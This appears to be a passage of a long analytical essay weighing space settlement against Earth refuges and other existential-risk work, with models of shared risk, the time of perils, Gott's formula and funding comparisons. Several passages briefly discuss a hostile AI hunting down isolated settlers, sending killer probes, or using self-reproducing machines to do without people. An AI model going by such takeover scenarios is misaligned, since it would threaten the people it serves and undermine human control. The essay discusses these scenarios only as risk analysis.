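Distance from Earth matters most if the biosphere never recovers. People in a refuge could not then wait a few decades and move back outside, so they would need self-renewing industry and a large enough population, just as settlers off Earth would. Nick D and Rob S accept that after the worst impacts or wars, an Earth refuge would have to be nearly as capable as a colony off Earth. It would still have full gravity, and its people could salvage metal and machines from ruined cities. But if living pathogens surrounded the refuge, one unnoticed leak could kill everyone, whereas the air and soil of Mars would not contain germs from Earth.

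Distance would also keep a settlement on Mars isolated. In a comment on the collaboration, John Schilling argued that a refuge on Earth would have to enforce its isolation through policy. Managers would be tempted to let in visitors, suppliers and relatives, particularly after years without an emergency. Another commenter pointed out that in a slow disaster, desperate people would try to break in. Against a human enemy, however, a submarine has the advantage of being hard to find, while everybody would know the location of a city on Mars, however distant.

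Neglect is perhaps the greatest danger for a refuge. A refuge costs money every year and is useless until a catastrophe happens, so politicians always have a reason to close it. The United States government kept a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia during the Cold War and shut it after a journalist revealed it in the early 1990s. In the adversarial collaboration, the advocate for space conceded that refuges on Earth should come first because they would be cheaper and easier. The advocate for Earth then conceded the whole debate, because a government could easily abandon a refuge, while bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions of dollars and need repeated votes.

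That second concession applies only to a settlement that no longer needs Earth. Until then, a government or company could end the supply flights, which would kill the colonists but be cheaper than bringing them home. For most of its construction, a settlement is therefore at least as exposed to budget cuts as a bunker, and cuts would be much worse for the people inside.

The residents of an independent settlement would repair the air plant, train doctors and make spare parts because their lives depended on it. People who leave a refuge after a year have little reason to learn how to make a motor. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Beckstead quotes, points out that a hundred survivors could not support an industrial society and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He suggests populating refuges with people who already live that way. A working city on Mars would preserve far more knowledge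 than such a refuge, but so would a surviving island nation, and Iceland and New Zealand already have universities, workshops and children.

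## Whether spreading out makes humanity safer in the long run

Refuges on Earth would be ready sooner than a settlement and would cost less, but they would all be on one planet. One argument for settlement holds even if a settlement takes centuries to build, because it concerns much longer periods. Over thousands of years, even a small yearly risk is likely to destroy a species that lives on one planet, but many worlds with separate risks would rarely all fail together.

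### Multiplying separate risks

Suppose each inhabited world has a 1 per cent chance per century of losing everyone. If humanity lived on one world, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. If it lived on two worlds with unconnected risks, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. As long as survivors resettled a dead world before the next century began, humanity would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years.

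Most of that benefit comes from resettlement. If nobody ever resettled a lost world, the chance that anyone was still alive on any of ten worlds after 100,000 years would be about 1 in 2,300. If there were only two worlds, but each took a thousand years to resettle the other, the chance would be about 20 per cent. So in the long run, a settlement that can only keep itself alive protects humanity much less than one that can also found another.

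Mathematical models of populations in general show a similar advantage under some conditions. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) compares one large colony with many small ones that collapse independently, where each individual has a fixed chance of surviving a collapse. A population with *n* colonies goes through *n* times as many collapses, yet it can survive in conditions that would wipe out a single colony. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that a species settling other stars can keep expanding as long as its colonies send out successful ships more often than they die. In *Extinction time in growth models subject to geometric catastrophes* (2021), however, dispersal can lengthen or shorten a population's life, depending partly on how fast colonies grow. Growth matters because a catastrophe is more likely to wipe out a small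 colony, and settlements off Earth would be small for generations.

The calculation for two worlds leaves out correlated failure. With shared causes included, the sum becomes

chance of losing every world in a century ≈ *s* + *u*^*n*

where *s* is the risk from shared causes, *u* is each world's risk from its own causes and *n* is the number of worlds. Adding worlds shrinks only the second term. The table keeps the total risk to each world at 1 per cent a century, with prompt resettlement, and shows the chance of lasting 100,000 years.

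| Worlds | No shared causes | A tenth of the risk shared | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 90% | 34% | 0.6% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 0.7% |

If a tenth of each world's risk is shared by all of them, going from two worlds to ten raises humanity's chance of survival only from 34 to 37 per cent. After the first few worlds, reducing the shared risk would help far more than settling another world.

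### The reply to The Economist

The Practical Ethics post that claimed a settled Mars would at least halve humanity's risk replied to an editorial in The Economist. The editorial called fears of extinction "claptrap", arguing that Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years and that neither war nor disease kills everyone. It also called trying to hide from extinction ignoble. The blogger compares settlers to Japanese villagers who moved uphill to escape tsunamis, and sees nothing ignoble in moving to safety unless they abandon others.

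The blogger puts the risk of extinction from natural dangers at no more than about one in a million a year, and the risk from human-made dangers far higher. At one in a million a year, people on a single planet would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving natural dangers for 100,000 years. The long-run case for settling other worlds therefore depends on human-made dangers, which are also the ones that worlds are most likely to share.

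The blogger concedes that a malevolent AI or an alien invasion would probably not spare a second world, but argues that removing the dangers to single worlds would still be valuable. This is right, but the claim that the risk would be "at least halved" is stronger. By the formula above, two worlds halve the risk only if shared causes make up no more than about half of it. With Ord's estimates and the survival chances assumed earlier, a finished settlement removed 31 per cent of the risk.

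### Thorstad's model

High risk also makes the distant future worth less, because fewer people are likely to see it. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in *High risk, low reward*. He starts by giving every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

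The expected value of the future is equal to that of four centuries like this one if existential risk stays at 20 per cent a century, and 999 if it stays at 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* ÷ *r*, which counts this century and all the expected later ones. The expected gain is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1.

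Other assumptions raise the value of cutting risk only a little if the risk stays at 20 per cent a century. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If the value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If the value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century.

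What could make the cut enormously valuable is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the period. If the peril lasts *N* centuries and the risk per century afterwards is *r*₂, the cut is worth

*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v* × (1 − *r*₂) ÷ *r*₂

The first part cannot exceed *f* × *v*. The second part is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance that the cut saves humanity and that people then survive the remaining perilous centuries. The table gives the result, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the perilous risk is 20 per cent.

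| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

One sentence in Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent, but his table and formula both give 16.

The perilous period must be short because humanity has to survive all of it to benefit from the safer time that follows. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, 11 per cent of surviving ten and about 1 in 70,000 of surviving fifty. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of death each day. It makes sense for that person to spend a great deal on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to spend the money on enjoying the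 time left. The later risk must also be very low, since even at 1 per cent a century humanity would survive only another 99 centuries on average.

### Whether settlement would end the time of perils

In this model, settlement would matter greatly if it lowered the later risk. Thorstad agrees that it could lower the risk from natural disasters, but these make up little of the total risk for people who put it at 20 per cent. He doubts that colonists on Mars would escape a hostile AI or an engineered pathogen that had overwhelmed Earth. He accepts that descendants scattered over many light years might have years to prepare for an approaching disaster, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia, which is far too long for the time of perils to be short.

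The arithmetic supports his view. If settlements cut a 20 per cent risk per century by 31 per cent from today onward, the risk would fall to 13.8 per cent and the future would be worth 6.2 centuries instead of four. Settlements would have to remove 99.5 per cent of the risk to bring it down to 0.1 per cent.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the perilous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage other dangers. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, considers this a big gap, and also thinks Thorstad underestimates how much settlement would help. He points out that a hostile AI sent by radio needs a receiver as well as a sender. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. War between distant worlds would be difficult and usually pointless.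 He notes that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight because they have so little to do with each other. With enough settlements, humanity could survive even if most of them were destroyed.

If each of ten settlements had an independent 10 per cent chance of isolating itself successfully, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one did. But their chances would not be independent if all ten faced the same adversary. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* objects that an AI could send a killer probe, which would work even if a settlement had no receiver, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in ten years. Rendall answers that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers, and that defenders would see the probe coming. He also suggests that some settlements might last by returning to Stone Age conditions, but this would work only on a planet where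 people could breathe outside.

Isolation also has a drawback over long periods, because isolated worlds cannot resettle one another after a population dies out. If all ten worlds stayed isolated, the chance of anyone surviving for 100,000 years would fall back to 1 in 2,300. Isolated settlements would therefore have to resume contact once the danger had passed, and they would need a way to tell when it had.

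### Dangers that settlement would create

Critics argue that settlement would make humanity less safe. The best-known case is *Dark Skies* (2020) by Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, explains that Deudney favours some uses of space, such as satellites that check whether countries keep arms treaties, but objects to colonies, mining and large structures there. Deudney fears wars over resources, wars between colonies or against Earth, and descendants so altered that they might cause our extinction.

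Deudney also worries about government on Earth. A world government with no outside enemy would have little reason to build up armed force. Once people lived on several worlds, each with its own government, fear of the others could push any of them towards tyranny. *Is space colonization desirable*, which collects excerpts from a review of the book, presents him as wanting to slow the race to space instead of abandoning it, and to delay settling Mars while countries strengthen the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement that bars them from owning territory in space.

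One of Deudney's fears is that people could steer asteroids towards Earth. The impact that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons of energy, two million times as much as the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Deudney thinks such an attack would be more plausible after settlement than between countries on Earth, because settlers on Mars would have better access to asteroids and Earth's stronger gravity makes it the easier planet to hit. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis by the charity Founders Pledge, rates the danger lower. Defenders would only have to make the asteroid miss Earth, and they would probably have months of warning. Anyone who could move a large asteroid could also build faster weapons, such as energy beams. This makes asteroids less worrying, but worlds could still go to war with those other weapons.

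Phil Torres, who writes on existential risk, made a broader argument in a 2018 journal article and summarised it for Nautilus. As people spread, natural selection and technology would divide them into species with different minds, languages and ideologies, which would find it hard to trust one another. This could create a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for protection and the other sees a threat, even if both want peace. On Earth, governments and courts keep such fears in check, but no police force could work between stars, because even radio signals would take years to travel between them. Deterrence might also fail, because a world with many possible enemies might not know which one had attacked it. Torres concluded that "every second of delayed colonization" would be immensely desirable (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, 2018).

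*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) recommends, because of a similar worry, that a civilisation leaving its star travel together. Splitting up would protect it against a single astronomical disaster, but astronomers can predict such disasters, and nobody can predict how separated societies will develop.

Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls settlement humanity's best bet for long-term survival but thinks its harms, including war, could far outweigh the benefits. He proposes agreeing on rules for space first, though he doubts that governments will do this in time.

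Crawford responds to Deudney by proposing a federal government that covers Earth and the settlements from the beginning. He borrows Deudney's idea of effective distance, the time it takes a message to travel between two places. By that measure, even Pluto, about five hours away by radio, is closer to Earth than Georgia was to New Hampshire in 1787, when Americans drafted their constitution and a letter between the two might have taken weeks. The United States then added 37 states without any of them becoming a dictatorship, though it did fight a civil war. But Crawford's plan starts from a world government, which does not exist. Worlds close enough to share a government would also be close enough to share computer programs and political movements, so his plan for preventing war would raise the risk of other failures that spread between worlds.

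Whether the new dangers outweigh the protection depends on how much risk Earth faced beforehand. If humanity on a single planet had a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century and settlement removed almost all of that risk, a war that killed everyone on every world would have to be nearly 1 per cent likely per century to cancel the benefit. If Earth faced only the natural risk of one in a million a year, a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a war per century would be enough.

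### Risks that could cross a galaxy

Settling other stars would put people out of reach of most weapons, but perhaps not of every danger. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a forum post by the pseudonymous JordanStone (2025), lists a few threats that might destroy a civilisation of any size, including machines that copy themselves and travel from star to star, and vacuum decay, the speculative collapse of the vacuum mentioned earlier. Each settled star would be another place where somebody might start such a disaster. If the chance of that were one in a million per century at each star, the total risk per century would be 0.1 per cent with a thousand stars and 63 per cent with a million. In 2026 JordanStone adopted another blogger's term for this idea, the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis".

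A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could leave any danger behind. But a disaster that spread at the speed of light would still catch them, unless the expansion of the universe had carried them permanently out of range. A stronger reply to the same post points out that most of these disasters either allow some defence or depend on doubtful physics. Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible or whether anyone could trigger it, but if someone could, spreading out would increase the number of people who might.

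### Ćirković's reply

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accuses Torres of treating three kinds of settlement as one. Messages take minutes or hours within the solar system. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which he compares to delays in ancient empires. The delays become long enough to produce some of the effects Torres describes only across a whole galaxy or beyond. Ćirković finds no support for the idea that a colony on Mars would lead to separate species and deadly war, any more than life on Earth will.

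He also thinks that attackers would be at a huge disadvantage between the stars. They would have to send an expedition across light years against people who had all the resources of their own system and could destroy whatever the attackers wanted to steal. The attackers could instead exploit billions of undefended stars. He also calculates that a weapon that destroyed the galaxy by pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would need the energy from converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and would take at least tens of millions of years to do it.

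These are good arguments against expecting wars for plunder, but weaker ones against expecting an attacker who strikes first out of fear, as Torres imagines, and would be satisfied with a ruined enemy. The energy calculation doesn't apply to self-copying machines, since they could kill a galaxy's inhabitants without moving any stars. Ćirković suggests that beings no longer shaped by natural selection will lose their taste for aggression, but this is speculative, and he concedes that different goals and ideologies could still cause conflict.

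Ćirković's strongest reply is that technology will probably make people more diverse even if they never leave Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. If diversity inevitably leads to war, staying on Earth would not protect humanity, and the only remedy would be to suppress diversity by force, a conclusion he finds repugnant. He adds that if humanity refused to expand, another intelligent species might fill the galaxy instead, and people might not share its values.

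### Which disagreements are about timing

Thorstad and Ćirković disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think that many light years of separation would give people time to prepare for some disasters. Ćirković argues from humanity's survival over millions of years, while Thorstad asks what could lower the risk within a few centuries. Their answers depend on how likely people are to survive long enough to spread that far. If that took a thousand years, people would have an 11 per cent chance of getting there at a risk of 20 per cent a century, and a 90 per cent chance at 1 per cent.

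Deudney and Crawford both want restraint on states but disagree about whether it could work in space. That disagreement would be much the same in 2100 or 2500. Waiting also does not resolve whether an AI would bother to pursue isolated settlers, or whether physics allows a catastrophe that no distance can stop. If such a catastrophe is possible, humanity would not be safe however many worlds it settled.

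The long-run argument also gives less reason to hurry than its supporters often suppose. At a risk of 1 per cent a century, waiting a hundred years would add at most a 1 per cent chance of extinction. If people used the time to halve the shared risk in the table's middle column, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a century, the chance that ten worlds would last 100,000 years would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. Waiting is a mistake only if people waste the time or later lose the means or the will to go.

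## How much effort settlement deserves now

The priority of settlement depends on what one more dollar or career would change now, given what others are already doing. Someone can therefore hope that humanity will live on many worlds and still think the next dollar should go to something else.

With Ord's threat estimates and the survival chances assumed earlier for each threat, a settlement that stood ready for a whole century would remove 5.8 percentage points of risk. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, money that brought completion forward by a year, to a date within that century, would remove 0.058 points. Ord puts the risk from AI alone at 10 points, so the same money would do more good there if it cut that risk by more than about one part in 170. Nobody can measure either effect well, so any ranking of the two causes relies on guesses about both.

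### Early risks first

The argument for addressing nearer-term risks before settlement is that a settlement would probably not be ready in time to protect anyone from them. A self-sustaining settlement is probably at least 45 years away and may be more than a century away, while AI, which many researchers rate as the largest danger, could become dangerous within a decade or two. If humanity gets through the early dangers, it can settle other planets afterwards, with better machines.

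Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling space quickly. He assumed that ten billion people could live around an average star and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars. On those assumptions, each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay would lose at most about a billionth of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a century's delay would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk by more than one part in ten million.

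In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends a similar order. Humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which risk is low and stays low. It should then take time to reflect on what kind of future it wants, and only after that try to fulfil its potential.

Bostrom's calculation does not address the insurance argument, however. It compares the benefits of settling early with the chance of ever settling, whereas people who want insurance would settle early to lower the risk of extinction. How well the sequencing argument works against them depends on when the danger comes. If risk halves every 15 years, a settlement finished in a century removes less than 1 per cent of the total, so waiting adds almost no risk. If risk stays flat for centuries, each year of waiting adds more. Thorstad's point that lasting high risk makes the distant future worth less also weakens Bostrom's calculation,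 which depends on that future being very valuable.

The argument also depends on how much people who do not yet exist should count. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* gives humanity a 1 per cent chance of surviving for the billion years that Earth will stay habitable. With ten billion people a century, the expected number of future people is a thousand trillion, even if nobody leaves the planet. Someone who counts only people already alive would ignore that number, but would still want to prevent a catastrophe that killed eight billion people. A city on Mars would not prevent such a catastrophe.

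### What has to start early

Supporters of starting now reply that long projects must begin well before anyone needs the results. If a settlement takes 100 years, work that starts in 2050 ends in 2150. Turyshev adds that experiments create an option, which can be worth having before anyone decides to use it.

This is a good reason to begin some parts of the work now, but not all of them. Starting a step late delays the finish only if it is on the longest chain of dependent steps, such as waiting for children to grow up, so whatever has to happen before the first births should happen soon. The million tonnes of cargo can wait, because rockets will probably be cheaper and robots more capable in 2045, and a fleet bought in 2027 would have no settlement to take its passengers to. Starting early can therefore be cheap, and the expensive stages can follow once the early ones have succeeded.

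### Gott's closing window

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, gives a different reason for haste, which is that people may soon stop flying in space. He relies on what he calls the Copernican principle, the idea that an observer's position is probably not special. Someone who looks at a thing at a random moment in its life has an even chance of seeing it in its first half. If so, its future will be at least as long as its past. More generally,

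chance of lasting at least *F* more years = age ÷ (age + *F*)

In 2006 human spaceflight was 45 years old, so this formula gave it an even chance of ending by 2051. Gott wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars before then, so that it could carry on after people on Earth stopped funding spaceflight. Human spaceflight is now 65 years old. The table applies his formula to the lead times estimated earlier.

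| Lead time | Chance that human spaceflight lasts that long | If work starts 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 59% | 50% |
| 100 years | 39% | 35% |
| 170 years | 28% | 25% |

If the lead time is a century, the formula gives little reason to hurry. Starting now instead of in 20 years raises the chance of finishing only from 35 to 39 per cent, because if the window closes within decades, a century-long project would fail whenever it began. The case for starting now is stronger for people who think a settlement could be finished quickly.

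Gott did think so. His colony would start with eight people and frozen eggs and sperm. He allowed 50 tons per person plus four crew vehicles, a total of 501 tons on the surface of Mars. Over 45 years, NASA's crewed programmes had put enough mass into orbit to deliver about 2,100 tons there. With four children per couple, the eight founders would become 8,000 people in 300 years. Launch capacity is no longer the obstacle, since SpaceX had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit by March 2026 with its existing rockets. But the plan leaves out the industry that makes spare parts, chips and medicines. Neither the eight founders nor their 8,000 descendants could run that industry unless robots did nearly all the work. Twenty of the 45 years Gott allowed for the colony have passed without a crewed landing.

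The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the formula does not follow from the Copernican principle. The principle supports a claim about a mixed crowd: of all the things now in progress, about half are in the first half of their lives. Once an observer knows how old a particular thing is, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last:

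chance of lasting at least *F* more years = *S*(age + *F*) ÷ *S*(age)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance that something of that kind lasts at least *t* years. This gives Gott's result only if *S*(*t*) falls in proportion to 1 ÷ *t*, which is a sensible assumption only when nobody can identify a typical lifespan. Dogs do have a typical lifespan, and in 1999 Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six oldest dogs in his department that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's formula each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott could have expected to win $3,000. He declined, and all six dogs had died by mid-2008.

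Gott replies that the oldest dogs are special because someone picked them for their age, and that the formula works for whole groups. He checked it on the 313 national leaders in office on the day he published it in 1993. Of the 312 cases settled when he wrote, 295 fell within the formula's 95 per cent range. Caves accepts that it works for groups chosen without regard to age, but human spaceflight is a single case of known age. The 95 per cent range is also too wide to help with planning. It runs from a thirty-ninth of the age to 39 times the age, which for human spaceflight today means a further 20 months to 2,535 years.

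Philosophers have become more favorable to the formula over time. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, called Gott's reasoning self-refuting, but in 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought the reasoning mostly right when one has no other information. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the more modest claim that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer.

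We know more about human spaceflight than the formula takes into account. Russia, the United States and China can each launch people, and all three would have to stop for it to end. A complete end within a few decades is therefore less likely than the formula implies. But ambitious programmes tend to be short. Apollo, for example, lasted from 1961 to 1972. SpaceX, which now aims to build a city on Mars, depends heavily on Elon Musk, who is 55, and his successors may not share his interest. Settlement funding could therefore end long before human spaceflight does.

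To strand humanity on Earth, the loss would also have to be permanent, and that would happen only if industry collapsed and nobody ever rebuilt it. Centauri Dreams' *Space Exploration* quotes Gott's warning that "Once lost, opportunities may not come again". His examples include the Chinese fleets that reached Africa in the fifteenth century and then stopped sailing. But European ships were crossing the oceans within a century, and China now has its own space station. Gott's formula gives humanity a 97.5 per cent chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years, which leaves plenty of time for a second attempt.

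Musk makes a similar claim without the formula. He often says that people can now take life to another planet for the first time in Earth's 4.5-billion-year history, and that they should do it while they can, because nobody knows how long the chance will last. FOX 29's *Elon Musk unveils SpaceX's latest plans for colonizing Mars* reports the first part of this from a 2025 talk, and Gizmodo adds that he gave a third world war as a reason to go. Such a war is the most plausible way for the chance to end, but it would also cut off any unfinished settlement. A Mars city needs peace on Earth until it can sustain itself, so someone who fears a war in the next few decades has a strong reason to spend money on preventing it, even if they care most about the city.

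### Leaving it to the next generation

A plan to settle space later can be postponed indefinitely. Gottlieb (2022) argues in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* that voters and politicians in democracies will keep putting settlement off.

One consideration is discounting, or caring less about benefits the further away they are. Gottlieb cites a telephone survey in which people would give up 45 lives a century from now to save one today, which implies a discount of about 4 per cent a year. Another survey found a ratio of up to 243 to one. When a researcher asked people how many future lives would make two programmes equally good, the typical answer implied only about three to one, or 1 per cent a year. The size of the effect depends on the wording, but at 4 per cent a year, a benefit that begins in 45 years counts for less than a fifth of one that begins today.

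Many people also don't see extinction as uniquely bad. Gottlieb describes a study that asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in the expected order, but only 23.5 per cent of those who did thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. Voters who share the majority's view have little reason to pay for insurance that matters only in the third case.

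The other reason is buck-passing. The generation that pays for a settlement gets almost none of the benefit, so it would prefer the next generation to pay. The next generation then faces the same choice, and people not yet born cannot punish anyone for leaving the expense to them. Gottlieb thinks this problem is worse for settlement than for climate change, because he expects a settlement of a million people to take at least five generations, while the effects of warming have already begun.

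He doubts that side benefits would win support for settlement. Mining helium-3 on the Moon for fusion fuel needs at most a small staffed outpost, and mining asteroids needs no colony. He doesn't find Apollo reassuring either. The United States paid for it to beat the Soviet Union, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from 4.4 per cent in 1966 to 0.5 per cent in 2018. In 1972, more than 60 per cent of Americans in one survey thought the country was spending too much on space.

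Gottlieb therefore fears that settlement will happen mainly in bad circumstances. People might rush to build a settlement in the three years before an asteroid arrives, or a totalitarian government might build one to secure its rule for centuries. He would rather change institutions, for example by creating assemblies that represent only future generations, or a second legislative chamber with a veto on their behalf.

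This is the best objection to the sequencing argument, because every generation will have some urgent danger to deal with first. People who accept the argument could guard against endless delay by naming in advance the conditions under which they would move money to settlement, such as a long period in which advanced AI has proved safe. Discounting harms all work on distant risks, but it does less harm to work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, because that work could save the people who pay for it. If voters are as short-sighted as Gottlieb thinks, public money for settlement will be the hardest to raise, and settlement will depend on unusually patient private backers.

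### Whether the two goals compete

The available spending figures cover different years and different kinds of work, but the gaps between them are large.

| Spending | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, research and development on Starship | $3.0 billion | 2025 |
| SpaceX, capital spending on its space business | $3.8 billion | 2025 |
| SpaceX, capital spending on AI | $12.7 billion | 2025 |
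| Reducing existential risk from AI, worldwide | $10 million to $50 million | 2020 |
| The international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons | $1.4 million | 2020 |

The first three figures are from SpaceX's prospectus and the last two are Ord's, as Gottlieb cites them. Not all of the Starship money counts as spending on settlement, since the rocket will also launch internet satellites and orbital data centres. Ord's figures are out of date. AI companies and governments have hired many more safety researchers since 2020, though their spending is hard to add up because companies mix safety work with product work. Governments also spend far more on preparing for disease than the budget of one treaty body. Even if spending on AI risk had grown twentyfold from Ord's upper figure, it would be only $1 billion, a third of what SpaceX spent developing Starship in 2025.

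Refuges designed to prevent extinction get very little funding. Navies and governments pay for submarines and bunkers, but for military reasons. Turchin and Green's highest estimate for equipping submarines already on patrol as refuges is $100 million, about what 12 days of Starship development costs.

Cutting the Starship budget would not pay for any of this. SpaceX expected to raise $75 billion from its 2026 share offering, according to *Elon Musk is deluded about life on Mars* (Whitehouse, 2026). The buyers wanted a return from a company that earned 61 per cent of its 2025 revenue from satellite internet and related services, and they would not have funded biosecurity instead. Criticising SpaceX for neglecting pandemics wrongly assumes that this money was available for preventing them.

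Those investors are paying for more than a backup of humanity. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on its space business. The company says in its prospectus that "The rapid emergence of the AI era intensifies the urgency of our mission", because AI could speed up both space exploration and progress on Earth. If that spending makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, it could add to the risk from AI, the one a settlement is least able to escape.

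The two goals compete for public money, donations and people. A government that pays for a lunar base has less to spend on vaccines, and a foundation can spend each grant only once. The size of each field matters to these funders because an extra $100 million would add a tenth to a $1 billion field but only a thirtieth to Starship's development budget. SpaceX would probably build the rocket without the extra money. Even a donor who cares only about Mars should therefore leave rockets to SpaceX and fund neglected work on births, closed habitats and small-scale industry.

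Careers are harder to redirect than money, although a specialist in air filters or water recycling could use much the same skills on a Mars habitat or a pandemic shelter. An AI researcher could turn to safety work within months, but a student who needs ten years of training may be ready only after the AI risk that Christiano warns of has passed or done its damage. For that student, the sequencing argument is a weaker reason to choose AI safety and a stronger reason to prepare for later dangers.

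### Early steps

Some early work would be worth doing on almost any view. Turyshev recommends three kinds of trial that could all run at the same time over the next 10 to 20 years.

The most widely useful trial would take place on Earth, with people living in a sealed habitat that provided a complete diet, recycled its air and water and kept all its waste. Researchers would cause failures, such as a lost crop, contaminated water or a broken cooling system, and measure how long the residents took to rebuild their reserves. The trial would also include at least one complete course of medical treatment, with drugs that pass their expiry dates and software that stops receiving updates. Biosphere 2 cost $150 million, which, without adjusting for inflation, is 5 per cent of what SpaceX spent on Starship development in 2025. The trial's results would help designers of underground refuges and pandemic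 shelters as much as designers of a Mars base.

Breeding mice in orbit, over several generations and at several levels of gravity, would matter mainly for settlement. It is good value even for a sceptic, because a clear result could settle whether settlers need rotating habitats, which would be expensive to build. If mice stay as healthy at Mars's gravity as in a centrifuge at Earth's gravity, the case for such habitats would be weaker. If only the mice at Earth's gravity are healthy, settlers would probably need them. If both groups are unhealthy, something other than gravity is to blame, perhaps radiation, and rotation would not help.

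The third kind of trial would test robots that dig, refine and manufacture, and that eventually replace their own worn parts, controls and measuring instruments. Such machines could help survivors on Earth rebuild industry after a collapse, but this trial carries a risk that the others don't, because an AI would need machines like these to do without people. Someone who worries most about AI might prefer to begin with digging and building, and postpone machines that can fully reproduce themselves until AI is easier to control.

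### When each priority wins

The last table lists the conditions that favour each priority. Where they conflict, how the risk changes over time should usually count most, because it affected the earlier results more than any other input. The 50-year mark comes from the comparison rule, in which a settlement that took longer than 50 years did worse than a good refuge over a century of constant risk.

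| Priority | Lead time | Threats | Shape of risk | Cost | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a settlement as soon as possible | Under about 50 years | Mostly dangers that distance stops | Flat or rising | Private investors pay for most of it | Gott, Musk |
| Reduce risk on Earth first and settle later | A century or more | Mostly AI and other new technology | High now, then falling | The same money and people could do either | Bostrom, Ord |
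| Build refuges on Earth first | Over about 50 years | War, eruptions, impacts and some pandemics | Flat | A refuge costs a small fraction of a settlement | Jebari |
| Do the research now and decide on a city later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Trials cost far less than ships and cities | Turyshev, the Weinersmiths |
| Agree on rules for space before settling it | Any | Mostly wars and tyrannies that settlement could cause | Rising as people spread out | Preventing conflict costs less than surviving it | Deudney, Kovic |
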